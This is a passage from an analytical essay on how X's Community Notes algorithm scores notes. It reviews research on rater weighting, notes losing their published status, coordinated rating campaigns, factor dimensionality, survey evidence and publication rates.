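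Goyal and colleagues argue that this kind of weighting favours the wrong raters. A rater who approves everything from one side and rejects everything from the other is very predictable, because the factors explain nearly all of those ratings. Someone who marks every note "Helpful" is predictable too, because the rater intercept accounts for the habit. A thoughtful rater whose views don't fit on a single axis has larger residuals and so less influence.

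They checked this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election, using a close variant of the weights that also adjusts for how hard each note is to predict. The weight rose sharply with a rater's distance from zero. This is a serious problem for an algorithm meant to reduce the influence of factional ratings, and better prediction doesn't solve it, because partisans' ratings are the easiest to predict.

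### Weighting raters by their response to quality

Goyal and colleagues' own proposal is quality-sensitive matrix factorization. It adds one number per rater, ρ_u, to the prediction:

r̂(u,n) = μ + i_u + ρ_u·i_n + f_u·f_n.

The new number, ρ_u, measures how strongly a person's ratings respond to a note's score once the model has removed leniency and factional taste. If one note scores 0.6 higher than another and the remaining part of a person's rating is typically 0.3 higher, ρ_u is about 0.5. A rater who follows only a faction or rates at random should have a value near zero. The standard model sets ρ_u to 1 for everyone. A penalty pulls each estimate towards 1, so newcomers start with ordinary influence.

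If the note's factor stays fixed, its score becomes

i_n = Σ ρ_u·d_un / (Σ ρ_u² + λ),

where d_un is the rating after subtracting the general level, leniency and the factional term, and λ is the penalty weight. In practice the differences in influence are moderate. The median rater had a value of 1.01, the lowest 1% were below 0.48 and the highest 1% were above 1.45. Values were only very slightly lower for raters far from zero (a rank correlation of −0.075), and the averages for the two sides were 0.98 and 1.01.

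This is useful only if a rater's sensitivity to quality is a lasting trait. Goyal and colleagues split each person's ratings into two random halves and estimated sensitivity in each half with a simpler method. The correlation between the halves was 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings, but only 0.33 for those with 20 to 50. The method therefore provides much more information about the most active raters than about occasional ones.

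Goyal and colleagues' main result is that the quality-sensitive model needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy. It did as well with about 15 ratings as the standard model did with 20, and as well with 96 as the standard model did with 160. For two-day periods in October 2024, they fixed the raters' values using earlier data, scored new notes from small samples of each note's ratings, and compared the results with scores from a later fit, when most of the ratings were in.

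Notes would appear sooner if they needed fewer ratings, but the test covered only notes that eventually received at least 200. It also compared each model's early estimates with its own later ones, so, as Goyal and colleagues point out, a model that quickly reached the same wrong answer every time would do well. They therefore ran simulations in which they knew each note's true quality. The new model reduced the squared error in the scores from 0.194 to 0.143 with 30% bad raters, and from 0.107 to 0.101 with none. The simulated raters behaved as the new model assumes, so these figures show how much it improves the scores when its assumptions hold.

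The quality-sensitive model is still circular, because it evaluates raters against scores that the raters produce. Unlike the 66% filter, it first removes the factional part of each rating, so people don't lose influence just for rejecting the other side's notes, but they do if their disagreements follow a pattern that the single factor misses.

### Notes that lose their status

A published note can still lose its helpful status. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* followed 437,396 notes from late 2022 to July 2024. Of these, 43,782 (10%) ever appeared publicly on a post, and 13,202 of those (30.2%) later lost their helpful status and disappeared.

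Notes disappeared more often from posts about politics or health and less often from posts about science or the economy. They also disappeared more often from the posts of verified users, older accounts and accounts with many followers, and more often from posts by left-leaning authors than from posts by right-leaning authors.

The number of ratings a note receives jumps when it is published. Researchers counted ratings in 15-minute intervals for four hours before and after publication and found an average jump of 39%. The jump was 17% for notes that stayed public and 90% for notes that later disappeared. Most of the new ratings were favourable, even for the notes that later disappeared.

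The researchers used past ratings to sort raters by how similar their views were to the note writer's. After publication, similar raters became more favourable and dissimilar raters less favourable, and the gap was widest for notes that later disappeared. In the core model, a note can gain approval and still lose its status because the extra approvals from the writer's side mostly raise its factor, while the rejections from the other side lower its intercept.

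Dissimilar raters supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in those eight hours. When the researchers reran X's algorithm without the ratings these people gave after publication, scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared. They conclude that notes disappear more because of polarized rating than because of poor quality. The rerun supports only part of this conclusion, because removing a note's most likely critics will usually raise its score whether or not they are right, and the algorithm depends on counting such people's views. The researchers also say they can't separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated action with their data.

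Chance probably explains some of the losses too. X publishes a note when its estimated score passes the threshold, and early estimates are noisy. Some notes will pass because their first raters happened to be unusually generous, and later ratings will bring their scores back below the threshold. For example, Note B's score dropped from 0.42 to 0.35 after one extra rejection.

X now tries to catch these cases before publication. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) lists two relevant safeguards: a model that predicts which notes will change status, and a waiting period in which a provisionally helpful note collects more ratings. However, notes that appear later do less to reduce reposts. In research that Alimohammadi and colleagues cite, posts received about 50% fewer reposts when a note arrived within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer when it arrived after about 48 hours.

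### Coordinated rating

Some people may rate a note after it appears because someone asked them to. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note rebutting a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and drug use, which reached helpful status about three hours after a contributor proposed it. The account that had made the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note "not helpful", and about 24 hours later the note was back at "Needs More Ratings". The appeal may not have caused the change, since many notes lose their status without one. But researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism found at least twenty other similar appeals from that Telegram channel and one other.

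Requiring approval from different sides makes coordinated manipulation harder than it is under a simple vote count, because the model treats a crowd that always votes together as one faction. But Selvam and colleagues, who include four members of X's Community Notes team, found that coordinated raters can still affect outcomes in the core model. They report that X has deployed countermeasures. X also looks for groups of accounts that rate the same notes together. The waiting period helps by giving uninvolved raters time to weigh in, and the random invitations help because an organizer can't choose whom X will invite.

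Weighting raters by their record adds some protection. Goyal and colleagues added simulated campaigns to the real ratings, in which groups of raters from one side marked down well-rated notes from the other. The scores of the targeted notes moved 8% to 39% less under the quality-sensitive model than under the standard one, depending on the size of the groups, so most of the movement remained. The simulated campaigners had the records of real, established raters, and raters with good records keep most of their weight when they start to misuse it.

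## Which disagreement the model detects

The factor in the Community Notes algorithm is the single dimension that best explains past ratings after accounting for raters' leniency and notes' general appeal. The algorithm has no information about what the factions are or how raters vote in elections, and Wojcik and colleagues had no prior information about raters' beliefs when they designed it. If most disagreements among raters were about football, the factor would separate the fans of rival clubs.

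The line therefore depends on what people rate. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) reports that political posts drew 76.6% of all ratings in data up to March 2025. The line also depends on who rates most, because the loss sums errors over ratings, not people. Andreou and Sirivianos found that the most active 1% of raters cast 23.1% of the ratings and the most active 10% cast 61.5%.

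### Why there is only one dimension

The model could give every rater and every note two factors and add the two products to the prediction. In the pilot, this added 10,349 numbers to estimate, leaving about four ratings for each number instead of six. When Wojcik and colleagues tried it, the error on ratings held back from the fit fell only from .076 to .073. They kept one factor to avoid fitting noise and to keep the results easier to interpret and reproduce. They expected to add more factors as the number of contributors grew.

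These figures are described as root mean squared errors, which would be surprisingly low for ratings that are nearly all 0 or 1. If they are mean squared errors instead, their square roots are 0.276 and 0.270, closer to what later researchers found. The improvement is small in either case.

With two factors, the model places each rater and each note on a map, and rotating the whole map around its centre by any angle leaves every prediction unchanged. A rater's left-to-right position therefore has no meaning until someone chooses a rotation. This makes the factors hard to interpret, but it doesn't affect the decision about which notes to publish, because the notes' intercepts are the same under any rotation.

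Lack of data is much less of a problem now. Andreou and Sirivianos had about 1,700 times as many ratings as the pilot, and the median note in their fit had 37 ratings, compared with 10 in the pilot. They report that every scorer in X's system still uses a single factor. X has added separate models for particular topics and for groups of raters defined by region, country or language, so the line of disagreement can differ between models.

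This loses information whenever people divide along several lines. Two raters may vote for the same party but disagree about whether to trust public health agencies. If both approve of a note about vaccines, they have agreed across a real divide, but a model that places them at the same point treats them as like-minded. Conversely, two raters who vote for different parties may both distrust health agencies, and the model counts their agreement as bridging even though they never disagreed about the note's subject.

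A single line can fit the ratings well even when raters disagree about more than one thing. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research on legislatures showing that when parties are strongly polarized, votes follow the party split even if members differ on several underlying issues.

### Comparing the factor with politics in 13 countries

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested whether the line that the model finds is political. They fitted the core model to 133 million ratings of 1.45 million notes from around the world. X does not publicly link contributors' profiles to their accounts, so they could not look up the raters' politics. Instead, they compared each note's factor with the politics of the person whose post the note was about. They reasoned that raters tend to approve of notes on posts by their political opponents, so if the factor is political, notes on left-wing and right-wing posts should mostly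 fall on opposite sides of zero.

The researchers estimated the politics of a post's author from the members of parliament that the author followed on X, and left out anyone who followed fewer than three. They used a statistical method to map politicians and followers according to who followed whom. They then used a survey of experts on political parties to place each account on two scales, one from left to right and one for hostility to elites and institutions.

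In the United States, the sign of a note's factor closely matched the party of the post's author. Factors were negative for 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress and positive for 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members. Members of Congress are an easy case, but across all US accounts with an estimated position, the post author's left-right position also predicted the sign of the note's factor, with an AUROC of 0.822.

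The researchers also tested how well the main divide in which politicians people follow, whatever it was about, predicted the sign of the factor in each of the 13 countries. The average AUROC was 0.808, with a range from 0.729 in Israel to 0.850 in Poland. In most of these countries, the main divide is close to left against right. In Japan and Brazil, the direction that best separated positive from negative notes also tracked attitudes to elites and institutions, so labeling the ends of the factor "left" and "right" would be inaccurate there.

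The researchers also compared raters' factors with the news outlets those raters cited when they wrote notes themselves. For each of 109 US outlets, they averaged the factors of the contributors who cited it. These averages correlated at 0.744 with an independent rating of the outlets' political bias.

The sign of the factor could have differed between countries, but notes on right-wing posts had negative factors in all 13. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute this to people who rate notes from more than one country. For example, 59.6% of people who had rated a Japanese note had also rated an American one, while only 7.3% of those who had rated an American note had rated a Japanese one. These shared raters put the countries on a common scale. Since the United States has the most notes, American disagreements probably have a large influence on where the model places raters from other countries.

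Most of the evidence concerns the people who wrote the posts, not the raters, and it covers only posts that were still online in March 2025. By then, authors had deleted 33.4% of posts with a published note but only 15.1% of the others. The comparison also can't show whether raters disagree along a second dimension, because the researchers fitted only one factor.

### A second line of disagreement

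Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the model with two factors to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters, taken from X's public data from June 2026. They then rotated the factors so that the first accounted for as much of the variation among notes as possible.

To find out how many factors the ratings support, they hid 2% of the ratings, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. The table gives the results for a later, smaller release of 55.7 million ratings, because X withdrew the June file before they could finish this test on it.

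| Factors per rater and note | Error on hidden ratings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.377 |
| 1 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.290 |
| 3 | 0.289 |

The second factor reduced the error by 6%, and its absolute reduction was about a quarter of the first factor's. The third factor barely reduced it. On the June ratings, the second factor also reduced the error, by slightly less.

Prediction is a better test of a factor here than the share of variation it covers. In the two-factor fit, the second factor covered 42.6% of the variation in the notes' positions. But when the researchers shuffled the ratings at random among the same pairs of raters and notes, which removed any real pattern, the second factor still covered about half the variation. The model fitted to the shuffled ratings predicted hidden ratings no better than a model with no factors.

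A second factor could improve predictions just by recording each note's topic. To rule this out, they removed all the notes they had identified as about COVID or Ukraine and estimated the raters' positions from eight other topics. They kept those positions fixed, used half of the COVID and Ukraine ratings to estimate the notes' positions, and predicted the other half. For COVID notes, the first factor lowered the error by 0.049 and the second by a further 0.064. For Ukraine notes, the reductions were 0.031 and 0.070. People's ratings of notes on topics such as guns, scams and immigration therefore helped predict their ratings of notes on COVID and Ukraine, and one factor could not capture all of that information.

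The researchers interpret the first factor as left against right and the second as trust in institutions, based on where notes on different topics fall. Immigration notes divide raters most on the first factor but are close to zero on the second. COVID and Ukraine notes are furthest from zero on the second, and on both subjects, some people doubt official or scientific sources. Raters with at least 50 ratings form two camps on the first factor but spread gradually along the second with no clear gap, so it would be misleading to call the second factor's two ends factions.

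There is stronger evidence that the second line exists than that it represents trust in institutions. Andreou and Sirivianos did not measure anyone's trust in institutions directly. The second line in their COVID and Ukraine test was also not clearly the same as the one in the main fit, because it correlated weakly, and about equally, with both main factors. Part of the second line may reflect region or language, since X's regional and language groups explain 7.1% of the variation in active raters' positions on it, compared with 3.9% on the first. Still, the trust interpretation fits what Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found in Japan and Brazil, where the single factor seemed to combine both kinds of disagreement.

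Notes that divide raters along the second line are much less likely to appear on posts. Among notes with at least 100 ratings, X had published 71.5% of the notes that divided raters least on both lines. In the same fifth of notes that were least divisive politically, it had published 11.7% of those that divided raters most on the second line. Notes that united raters on the second line but split them politically almost never appeared (0.45%).

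It would be easy to conclude that X is wrongly withholding thousands of notes because it uses only one factor. Andreou and Sirivianos don't estimate how many notes would change status with a second factor, and they say that these notes would remain unpublished under the current rule. Their scores are low in both fits. Among the least politically divisive notes, the average intercept fell from 0.79 to 0.58 across the range of the second line with one factor, and from 0.80 to 0.56 with two. (These values are on a different scale from X's thresholds.)

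The second factor shows that such a note scores low because people at one end of the second line find it helpful and people at the other end don't. With only one factor, it looks like a mediocre note that few people feel strongly about. X would have to change its rule to use the second factor. Requiring agreement along both lines would be stricter than the present rule, and accepting agreement along either would be more permissive. If the aim is to publish only what people with different views accept, withholding a note that splits people over trust in institutions may be right.

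### A minority that the line does not separate

The second line in the 2026 data has many people at both ends. A small group with its own objection is in a weaker position. In a balanced version of the rent-control panel, 20 raters at +1 favour caps and 20 at −1 oppose them. Two raters on each side use wheelchairs. A note explains rent caps fairly but dismisses step-free access as a luxury. All four wheelchair users reject it, and the other 36 raters approve.

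With the same values as before (μ of 0.2, rater intercepts of zero and the 2022 penalties), the note's score is

i_n = (0.9 − 0.2) / 1.15 ≈ 0.61.

The note's score of 0.61 is far above the threshold of 0.40. Its factor is exactly zero, because each side has 18 approvals and two rejections. If three of the four wheelchair users favoured caps, the factor would be −0.05, and if all four did, it would be −0.10, but the score would still be 0.61. The note bridges the divide very well by the model's measure, although all four wheelchair users reject it.

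The note would still pass if the group were much larger. If 12 of the 40 raters shared the objection, six on each side, the note would have 70% approval and a score of 0.43. Note A from the original panel also had 70% approval, and the other 30% all rejected it, but it scored 0.26. The only difference is that the people who rejected Note A were at one end of the model's line. When an objection is unrelated to that line, the algorithm works like a head count. If everyone else approved, 34% of raters would have to object to stop the note, or roughly 15% under the stricter assumption that rater intercepts average 0.19.

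The wheelchair users have little chance of changing the line. Suppose all 40 people rate 100 notes. Sixty notes split the panel evenly over rent caps, and five are rejected only by the wheelchair users. Without any factors, the squared errors total 60 × 40 × 0.25 = 600 on the 60 rent notes and 5 × 40 × 0.09 = 18 on the five. A model with one factor will therefore use it to fit the rent dispute. It will attribute the wheelchair users' extra rejections mainly to their being slightly strict raters, and so discount their rejections a little.

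Some of X's other checks also miss the problem. The note has 90% approval both among raters with positive factors and among those with negative factors, so separate conditions for each side would not stop it. If the note is published, the 66% filter counts the four rejections as mistakes, provided they came early enough. The check on repeated complaints is more likely to catch the problem if all four raters give the same reason.

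A second factor would not necessarily protect the group either. Suppose the model did find a line that put the four wheelchair users two units away from the other 36 raters. The note would still score 0.61 if zero were at the average rater, but it would drop to 0.24 and fail if zero were halfway between the two groups. The penalty on raters' factors favours putting zero at the average rater. To protect a small group reliably, the rule would have to use that group's approval directly.

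### Inferred and declared factions

An aggregation rule can do that if it has data on who belongs to the group. A developer can ask raters about their party, position on an issue, religion or language instead of inferring factions from ratings.

| Basis for the factions | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Past ratings | Many ratings from each person, on notes that others have rated too | Rare objections, objections that cut across the main line, and newcomers' views |
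| Party | Honest answers, and parties that reflect the main divisions | Disputes within a party, and people without one |
| Position on the issue | A fair question for every new topic | Objections that the question doesn't ask about |
| Religion | Willingness to give sensitive information, and enough members of each religion | Disagreements among people of the same religion |
| Language | Enough raters in each language | Political differences among speakers of the same language |

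Declared factions can be used as soon as a person starts rating, while the factor model treats newcomers as moderates until it has enough data. Declared factions also keep their meaning when the mix of topics changes. Wojcik and colleagues cite an earlier project that identified self-described Democrats and Republicans on Twitter and ranked users whose tweets both groups liked. Such a ranking is easy to explain to the public, but it has the same weakness as a single factor if people also disagree about something other than party.

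Asking raters for their position on each issue solves part of this problem. PARETO, a study of AI answers to contested questions, defines its sides this way. This method would still miss the wheelchair users as a group, because they are on both sides of the question about rent caps.

Declarations are easier to fake than rating patterns. Someone can pass as an opponent by ticking a different box, but has to rate like an opponent on many notes to mislead the factor model. This matters on a public website that anyone can join, but less for a developer who recruits and pays a panel and can record its members' declarations before they know which items they will rate.

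Knowing which group people belong to doesn't help if too few of them take part. Of the 2.33 million notes Andreou and Sirivianos examined, only 1,921 were in Greek script, and their median number of ratings was 19, about half the median for all notes. X published 7.76% of the Greek notes, compared with 10.85% overall. After adjusting for the number of ratings, the researchers estimated the Greek rate at 11.68%, so the shortfall came mainly from a lack of raters rather than from how the algorithm scored the notes. X's models for separate groups did not help, since none of the 149 published Greek notes got its status from one of those models.

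Any rule based on declared factions is also noisy when each group has few raters. Suppose a rule requires approval from at least half the raters in every group, and four people from each group rate an item. If 70% of a group's members would approve of the item, the chance that fewer than two of its four raters approve is still 8%. With ten separate groups like this, the item fails in at least one 58% of the time. Protecting more groups therefore requires many more raters or a lower approval threshold for each group.

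A cheaper option is to use declared groups to check the results of a model that infers its own. Wojcik and colleagues asked people in a separate survey which political party they supported and whether they found the selected notes helpful, but never gave the algorithm the answers. A developer could ask a sample of raters about religion or disability in the same way and look for items that pass even though nearly everyone in one of those groups rejects them.

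## What passes the test and what is held back

The survey in which Wojcik and colleagues asked people about their party also tested whether matrix factorization chose better notes than the 84% rule. It is still the most direct evidence for the method. All the researchers worked at Twitter, so the company was testing its own product.

### The Birdwatch surveys

After a pilot in August 2021, the team surveyed 7,387 people in December 2021 to choose between candidate algorithms and 15,935 in April 2022 to evaluate the chosen one. The respondents were a stratified random sample of Twitter users, and none took part in Birdwatch.

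Each respondent was randomly assigned to one of three groups and saw a post that a Birdwatch contributor had annotated. The control group saw the post alone, and the treatment group saw it with the note. Both groups said whether they agreed with a statement summarizing the post's main claim, so the difference between their answers measures the effect of showing the note. The third group saw the post with the note and said whether the note helped them understand the issue.

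The December wave tested 38 notes that had each scored well under at least one candidate algorithm. People who saw a note selected by factorization were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw the post alone. The reduction was 22% for notes selected by the 84% rule. Perceived helpfulness also rose over the baselines, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans.

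The first two rows of the table show the unweighted regression estimates as percentages. These reductions are smaller than the weighted ones of 22% and 41%, but the pattern is the same.

| December 2021 | Notes the 84% rule chose | Notes factorization chose |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the post without seeing the note | 23% | 32% |
| Agreed with the post after seeing the note | 20% | 21% |
| Democrats who found the note helpful | 71% | 75% |
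| Independents who found the note helpful | 41% | 51% |
| Republicans who found the note helpful | 35% | 47% |

Agreement ended up at about the same level under both rules when people saw a note. Factorization had the larger effect because more people believed its posts before seeing a note. This may count in the algorithm's favour, since a note is most useful on a post that people believe. But it also means the two rules were compared on posts with different amounts of false belief to correct.

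Factorization was also much more selective. The notes that the old 84% rule chose account for 4,027 of the 4,512 responses in this analysis (89%), while those that factorization chose account for 1,081 (24%). At least 596 of those 1,081 responses must concern notes that both rules chose. Any sensible rule should do better when it keeps only the notes it scores highest. A fairer test would have raised the old rule's threshold until it chose equally few notes.

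The helpfulness figures are also uncertain. The 47% for Republicans has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the rise from 35% could be due to chance.

The April wave was larger but did not include the 84% rule as a comparison. It tested 46 new notes that factorization had scored at 0.30 or higher, including some below the publication threshold of 0.40. The notes made people about 26% less likely to agree with the posts. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, which is good evidence that the notes informed people on both sides. The notes and posts differed from those in December, so the fall from 41% to 26% does not show that the algorithm got worse.

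In April, 64% of respondents found the notes helpful and 20% found them unhelpful. But 78% of Democrats called them helpful, compared with 53% of independents and 48% of Republicans. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the score on a balanced panel follows the average of the two sides' approval rather than the lower of the two.

The researchers found no significant effect when they asked people whether the post was accurate, instead of whether they agreed with its claim. They suspect that some people accept a correction but still call the post accurate because they feel it expresses a larger truth.

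A high score did not guarantee that a note was correct. The researchers started with 103 notes that scored at least 0.30 and removed 57, three of them for factual errors on matters of broad public interest. The survey therefore tested a cleaner set of notes than the algorithm alone would have selected.

Twitter also ran an experiment on the live platform between July and September 2022. Users who could see published notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the annotated posts than users who could not. This is strong evidence that published notes affect behaviour, but it doesn't show that bridging selects notes better than another rule would.

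### Before and after the change of rule

Outside researchers have since used the change of algorithm as a natural experiment. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the eight months before Twitter dropped the 84% rule on 28 February 2022 with the seven months after. The researchers fitted the same factor model to both periods, which together covered 8,805 notes.

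Before the change, the raters' factors formed two distinct clusters. Afterwards the clusters gradually became less distinct, and the notes' factors changed in the same way. The raters' leniency and the notes' intercepts did not change significantly.

The researchers also checked the pattern without using the factor model. They linked each rater to the writers whose notes that rater consistently liked or disliked. The share of negative links rose from 32% to 39%, so people criticized one another's notes more often. The researchers then measured alignment, which is how neatly the links divide people into two camps, with positive links inside each camp and negative links between them. Alignment is 1 for a perfect division and 0 for one no neater than chance. It fell from 0.74 to 0.65, so the criticism followed camp lines less closely.

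When the researchers included only people who had been active in both periods, alignment fell further, to 0.62, and the share of negative links rose to 45%, so new arrivals do not fully explain the change. A banner in the rating interface had told contributors that a note now needed agreement between people who had sometimes disagreed, which gave contributors a reason to rate differently.

However, no comparison group kept the old rule, and Bertani and colleagues say their design cannot establish causation. They also did not compare topics. Russia invaded Ukraine four days before the change, and notes about Ukraine divide raters mainly along the second line of disagreement. More of these notes could blur the two clusters even if nobody became less partisan.

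Rating Impact can explain little of the increase in negative ratings, because it began only in September 2022, the last month Bertani and colleagues studied. They suggest that it caused the increase because contributors could earn it more easily by rejecting a flawed note than by checking a good one.

They also tested whether the notes themselves improved. They drew 80 notes at random from each period and recruited ten people online to judge each one. On average, 58% of the judges found a note from the earlier period helpful, compared with 64% for the later period, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). They sampled notes regardless of status, so the test could show whether contributors wrote better notes but not whether the algorithm picked better ones.

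The new algorithm assigned a verdict to a smaller share of notes than the old rule did. Bertani and colleagues describe this as trading coverage for stronger agreement, and the lower coverage is still the method's main drawback.

### How many notes X publishes

X publishes roughly one proposed note in nine. In data up to March 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 11.97% of notes calling a post misleading reached "Helpful" status, 2.81% reached "Not Helpful", and the other 85.22% had neither verdict. In Andreou and Sirivianos' data from June 2026, the publication rate was 10.85%. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) puts the rate at about 10% and describes it as declining.

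Some published figures are lower because their totals include notes arguing that a post needs no correction, which are not meant for public display. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) includes these notes and found that 8.3% of 1.6 million notes from the system's first four years were "Helpful". Such notes make up 27% of the total in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, and leaving out that share would raise the 8.3% to about 11%.

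The rate for posts is slightly higher, since a post can have several notes. Mohammadi and colleagues found that 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note ever received a helpful one.

The rate varies a lot by subject. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used keywords to find notes about four elections and compared them with all notes in the same country from a month before the vote to a week after it.

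| Election | Election notes published | All notes published |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

The "all notes" column includes the election notes, so the gap between election notes and other notes is wider than the table shows. By contrast, 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation reached "Helpful".

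Rates also differ by who wrote the post. At most 3% of Elon Musk's annotated posts received a published note, compared with less than 0.1% for Kamala Harris's campaign account. Parody, entertainment and conspiracy theory accounts had high rates. The rate was 9.7% for accounts that Twitter had verified as being of public interest before it changed its verification policy in 2022, and 14.0% for unverified accounts.

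In the United States, 12.9% of annotated posts by right-leaning users received a published note, compared with 8.3% for left-leaning users. The comparison covers only posts that were still online. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti warn that left-leaning users may have deleted more of their corrected posts, which would produce at least part of the gap.

Published notes also often arrive late. Notes that reached "Helpful" in early 2025 did so a median of 4 hours and 47 minutes after submission and 15 hours and 17 minutes after the original post. Much of the delay therefore comes before anyone has written the note. Bertani and colleagues put the half-life of reposts at about six hours, so many misleading posts have done most of their spreading by the time a note is published.

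### Why most notes stay unpublished

A note can remain unpublished because too few people have rated it, because one faction rejects it, or because it is bad. X uses the status "Needs More Ratings" for all three cases, so it is hard to tell which one applies.

Too few ratings is the easiest cause to check. Of the 1.88 million notes in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, 1.45 million remained after they applied X's minimum numbers of ratings. The other notes, about 23%, could not have received a verdict. Those that remained averaged 92 ratings each, although a few very popular notes pull the average up.

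A note can also have plenty of ratings but too few from one side. The note that scored only 0.13, for example, had seven approvals from one faction and no ratings from the other.

More attention to a post does not reliably produce a "Helpful" note. The most annotated post in Mohammadi and colleagues' data, Donald Trump's August 2023 post of his police mugshot, attracted 90 notes, and none became "Helpful". The researchers suggest that competing notes may split the available ratings, but they did not test this.

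Some heavily rated notes clearly go unpublished mainly because one side rejects them. The notes that Andreou and Sirivianos compared all had at least 100 ratings, so a shortage of ratings can't explain why X had published almost none of those that split raters only along political lines.

Raters can also disagree about plain facts. During the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election, a rumour spread that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a batch of ballots. DiResta, in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, reports that users wrote about fifty notes to debunk the claim. None appeared, because the raters did not agree on facts that anyone could verify. The factor model treats such a disagreement the same way as a difference of values.

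Poor quality is the hardest cause to measure. Only 2.81% of notes reached "Not Helpful", but that figure leaves out bad notes that one faction likes. These usually remain at "Needs More Ratings", as do good notes that one faction dislikes.

In the random sample of 160 notes that Bertani and colleagues used, 118 had at least as many judges who found them helpful as unhelpful. This suggests that most notes are not obviously bad, yet X publishes only about a tenth of notes. The evidence is rough, because the sampled notes date from 2021 and 2022 and the judges rated helpfulness rather than accuracy.

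The best-known figure on accuracy comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, the group reported in 2024 that X never publicly displayed 74% of accurate notes about that year's US presidential election. Calculating what share of the withheld notes were accurate would also require a count of the inaccurate ones.

If X published 26% of accurate election notes but only 6.9% of all proposed election notes, then at most about 27% (6.9/26) of the proposed notes were accurate. Either most election notes were inaccurate or, more plausibly, the two groups of researchers looked at different kinds of notes. The share of withheld notes that are accurate remains unknown.

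Simulations avoid this problem because the researchers decide in advance which notes are good. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the algorithm suppressed a substantial fraction of the helpful notes. According to Mohammadi and colleagues' summary, the study covered more than 15,000 simulated datasets and found that even a small fraction of poor raters could keep good notes from being published. One rater bias in the simulations was marking down notes by writers with opposing political views. The results show how the algorithm can fail, but how well they estimate the number of good notes suppressed on X depends on how closely the simulated raters resemble real ones.

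### What published notes have in common

In research that Mohammadi and colleagues review, citing a source made a note 2.33 times as likely to reach "Helpful", while a source that seemed politically biased reduced its chances. Raters found very emotional notes less helpful than neutral ones. They gave higher ratings to notes that stayed close to the post's subject and to notes whose sources were balanced or had a good factual record.

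These comparisons don't show how much of the preference for a neutral tone and a source that both sides trust comes from bridging. One would expect a bridging algorithm to favour notes with these traits, but an ordinary vote might too, since most people prefer a well-sourced note. Having a source also does little to distinguish a note, because 96.2% of the notes that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analysed contained a link.

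The type of claim also matters. Raters can usually check whether an account is impersonating someone or a link leads to a scam, and neither political side gains from defending it. The high publication rate for these notes may also reflect repetition, since raters who approve of one note will probably approve of others like it. The most prolific contributor in Mohammadi and colleagues' data wrote 33,186 notes about cryptocurrency scams and impersonators, apparently using automation, and linked only to one antivirus site.

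Blandness alone does not give a note a high score, though these patterns might suggest that bridging simply selects bland material. A note needs strong approval to pass. Suppose a note offends nobody, and every rater on both sides marks it "Somewhat helpful", so that its mean rating is 0.5. With the values used earlier, it scores (0.5 − 0.2)/1.15 ≈ 0.26, well below the 0.40 needed to pass.

The survey results also count against the charge that the chosen notes have little substance. The notes that factorization chose in December 2021 were on posts that 32% of people believed when they saw no note. The notes reduced that belief considerably, which empty notes would be unlikely to do. A short note giving the real date of a misleading video, for example, can be neutral in tone and still contradict the post completely.

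Notes about elections pass less often than other notes, and notes about scams pass far more often. Most ratings go to political posts, where agreement is hardest to reach. The published notes therefore give a misleading picture of what contributors think needs correcting.

Wojcik and colleagues warned in 2022 that the algorithm needs some agreement across parties to work and that, in an extreme case, it might identify good notes only on trivial topics. They also wrote that they had seen good notes on contentious political and health topics in practice. The later figures support both statements, since X publishes political notes but at a reduced rate.

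### Precision over coverage

Wojcik and colleagues, who designed the algorithm, say they made this choice deliberately because they valued precision over recall. Precision is the share of published notes that deserve publication, and recall, or coverage, is the share of deserving notes that the algorithm publishes. The designers worried that a widely seen bad note would harm both the community and Twitter's reputation.

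Avoiding false corrections is a reasonable priority for a label that appears under someone else's post. A false correction does harm, and readers who notice a few may stop trusting the other notes. Missing a good note just leaves the post as it was.

The argument is weaker when delay or silence does harm, because the precision of the few published notes is then little help. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* reports that the think tank Demos examined the summer 2024 riots in the United Kingdom and concluded that Community Notes failed to mitigate the false information that fuelled the crisis. One reason was that the notes were largely invisible to users during the riots.

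Low coverage may also reduce the supply of notes. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* uses a regression discontinuity design, comparing contributors whose notes fell just above or just below the publication threshold. The two groups' notes were almost equally good, so later differences between the groups probably come from publication itself. Contributors whose notes were published went on to write more, and Mohammadi and colleagues report that publication raised the retention of first-time contributors by 5%. About nine in ten notes go unpublished, so most writers never get that encouragement.

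X could publish more notes by lowering the threshold. In the rent-control example, Note D, the weaker attempt at balance, scored 0.36, while the two one-sided notes scored 0.26 and 0.25. A threshold of 0.35 would admit Note D and exclude the other two, but lowering it to 0.25 would also admit the partisan notes that the algorithm was built to stop. Lowering the threshold mainly helps notes that both sides moderately like. It does little for an accurate note that one side strongly rejects, unless X lowers it so far that inaccurate notes with the same pattern of support can pass too.

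### The Oversight Board's opinion

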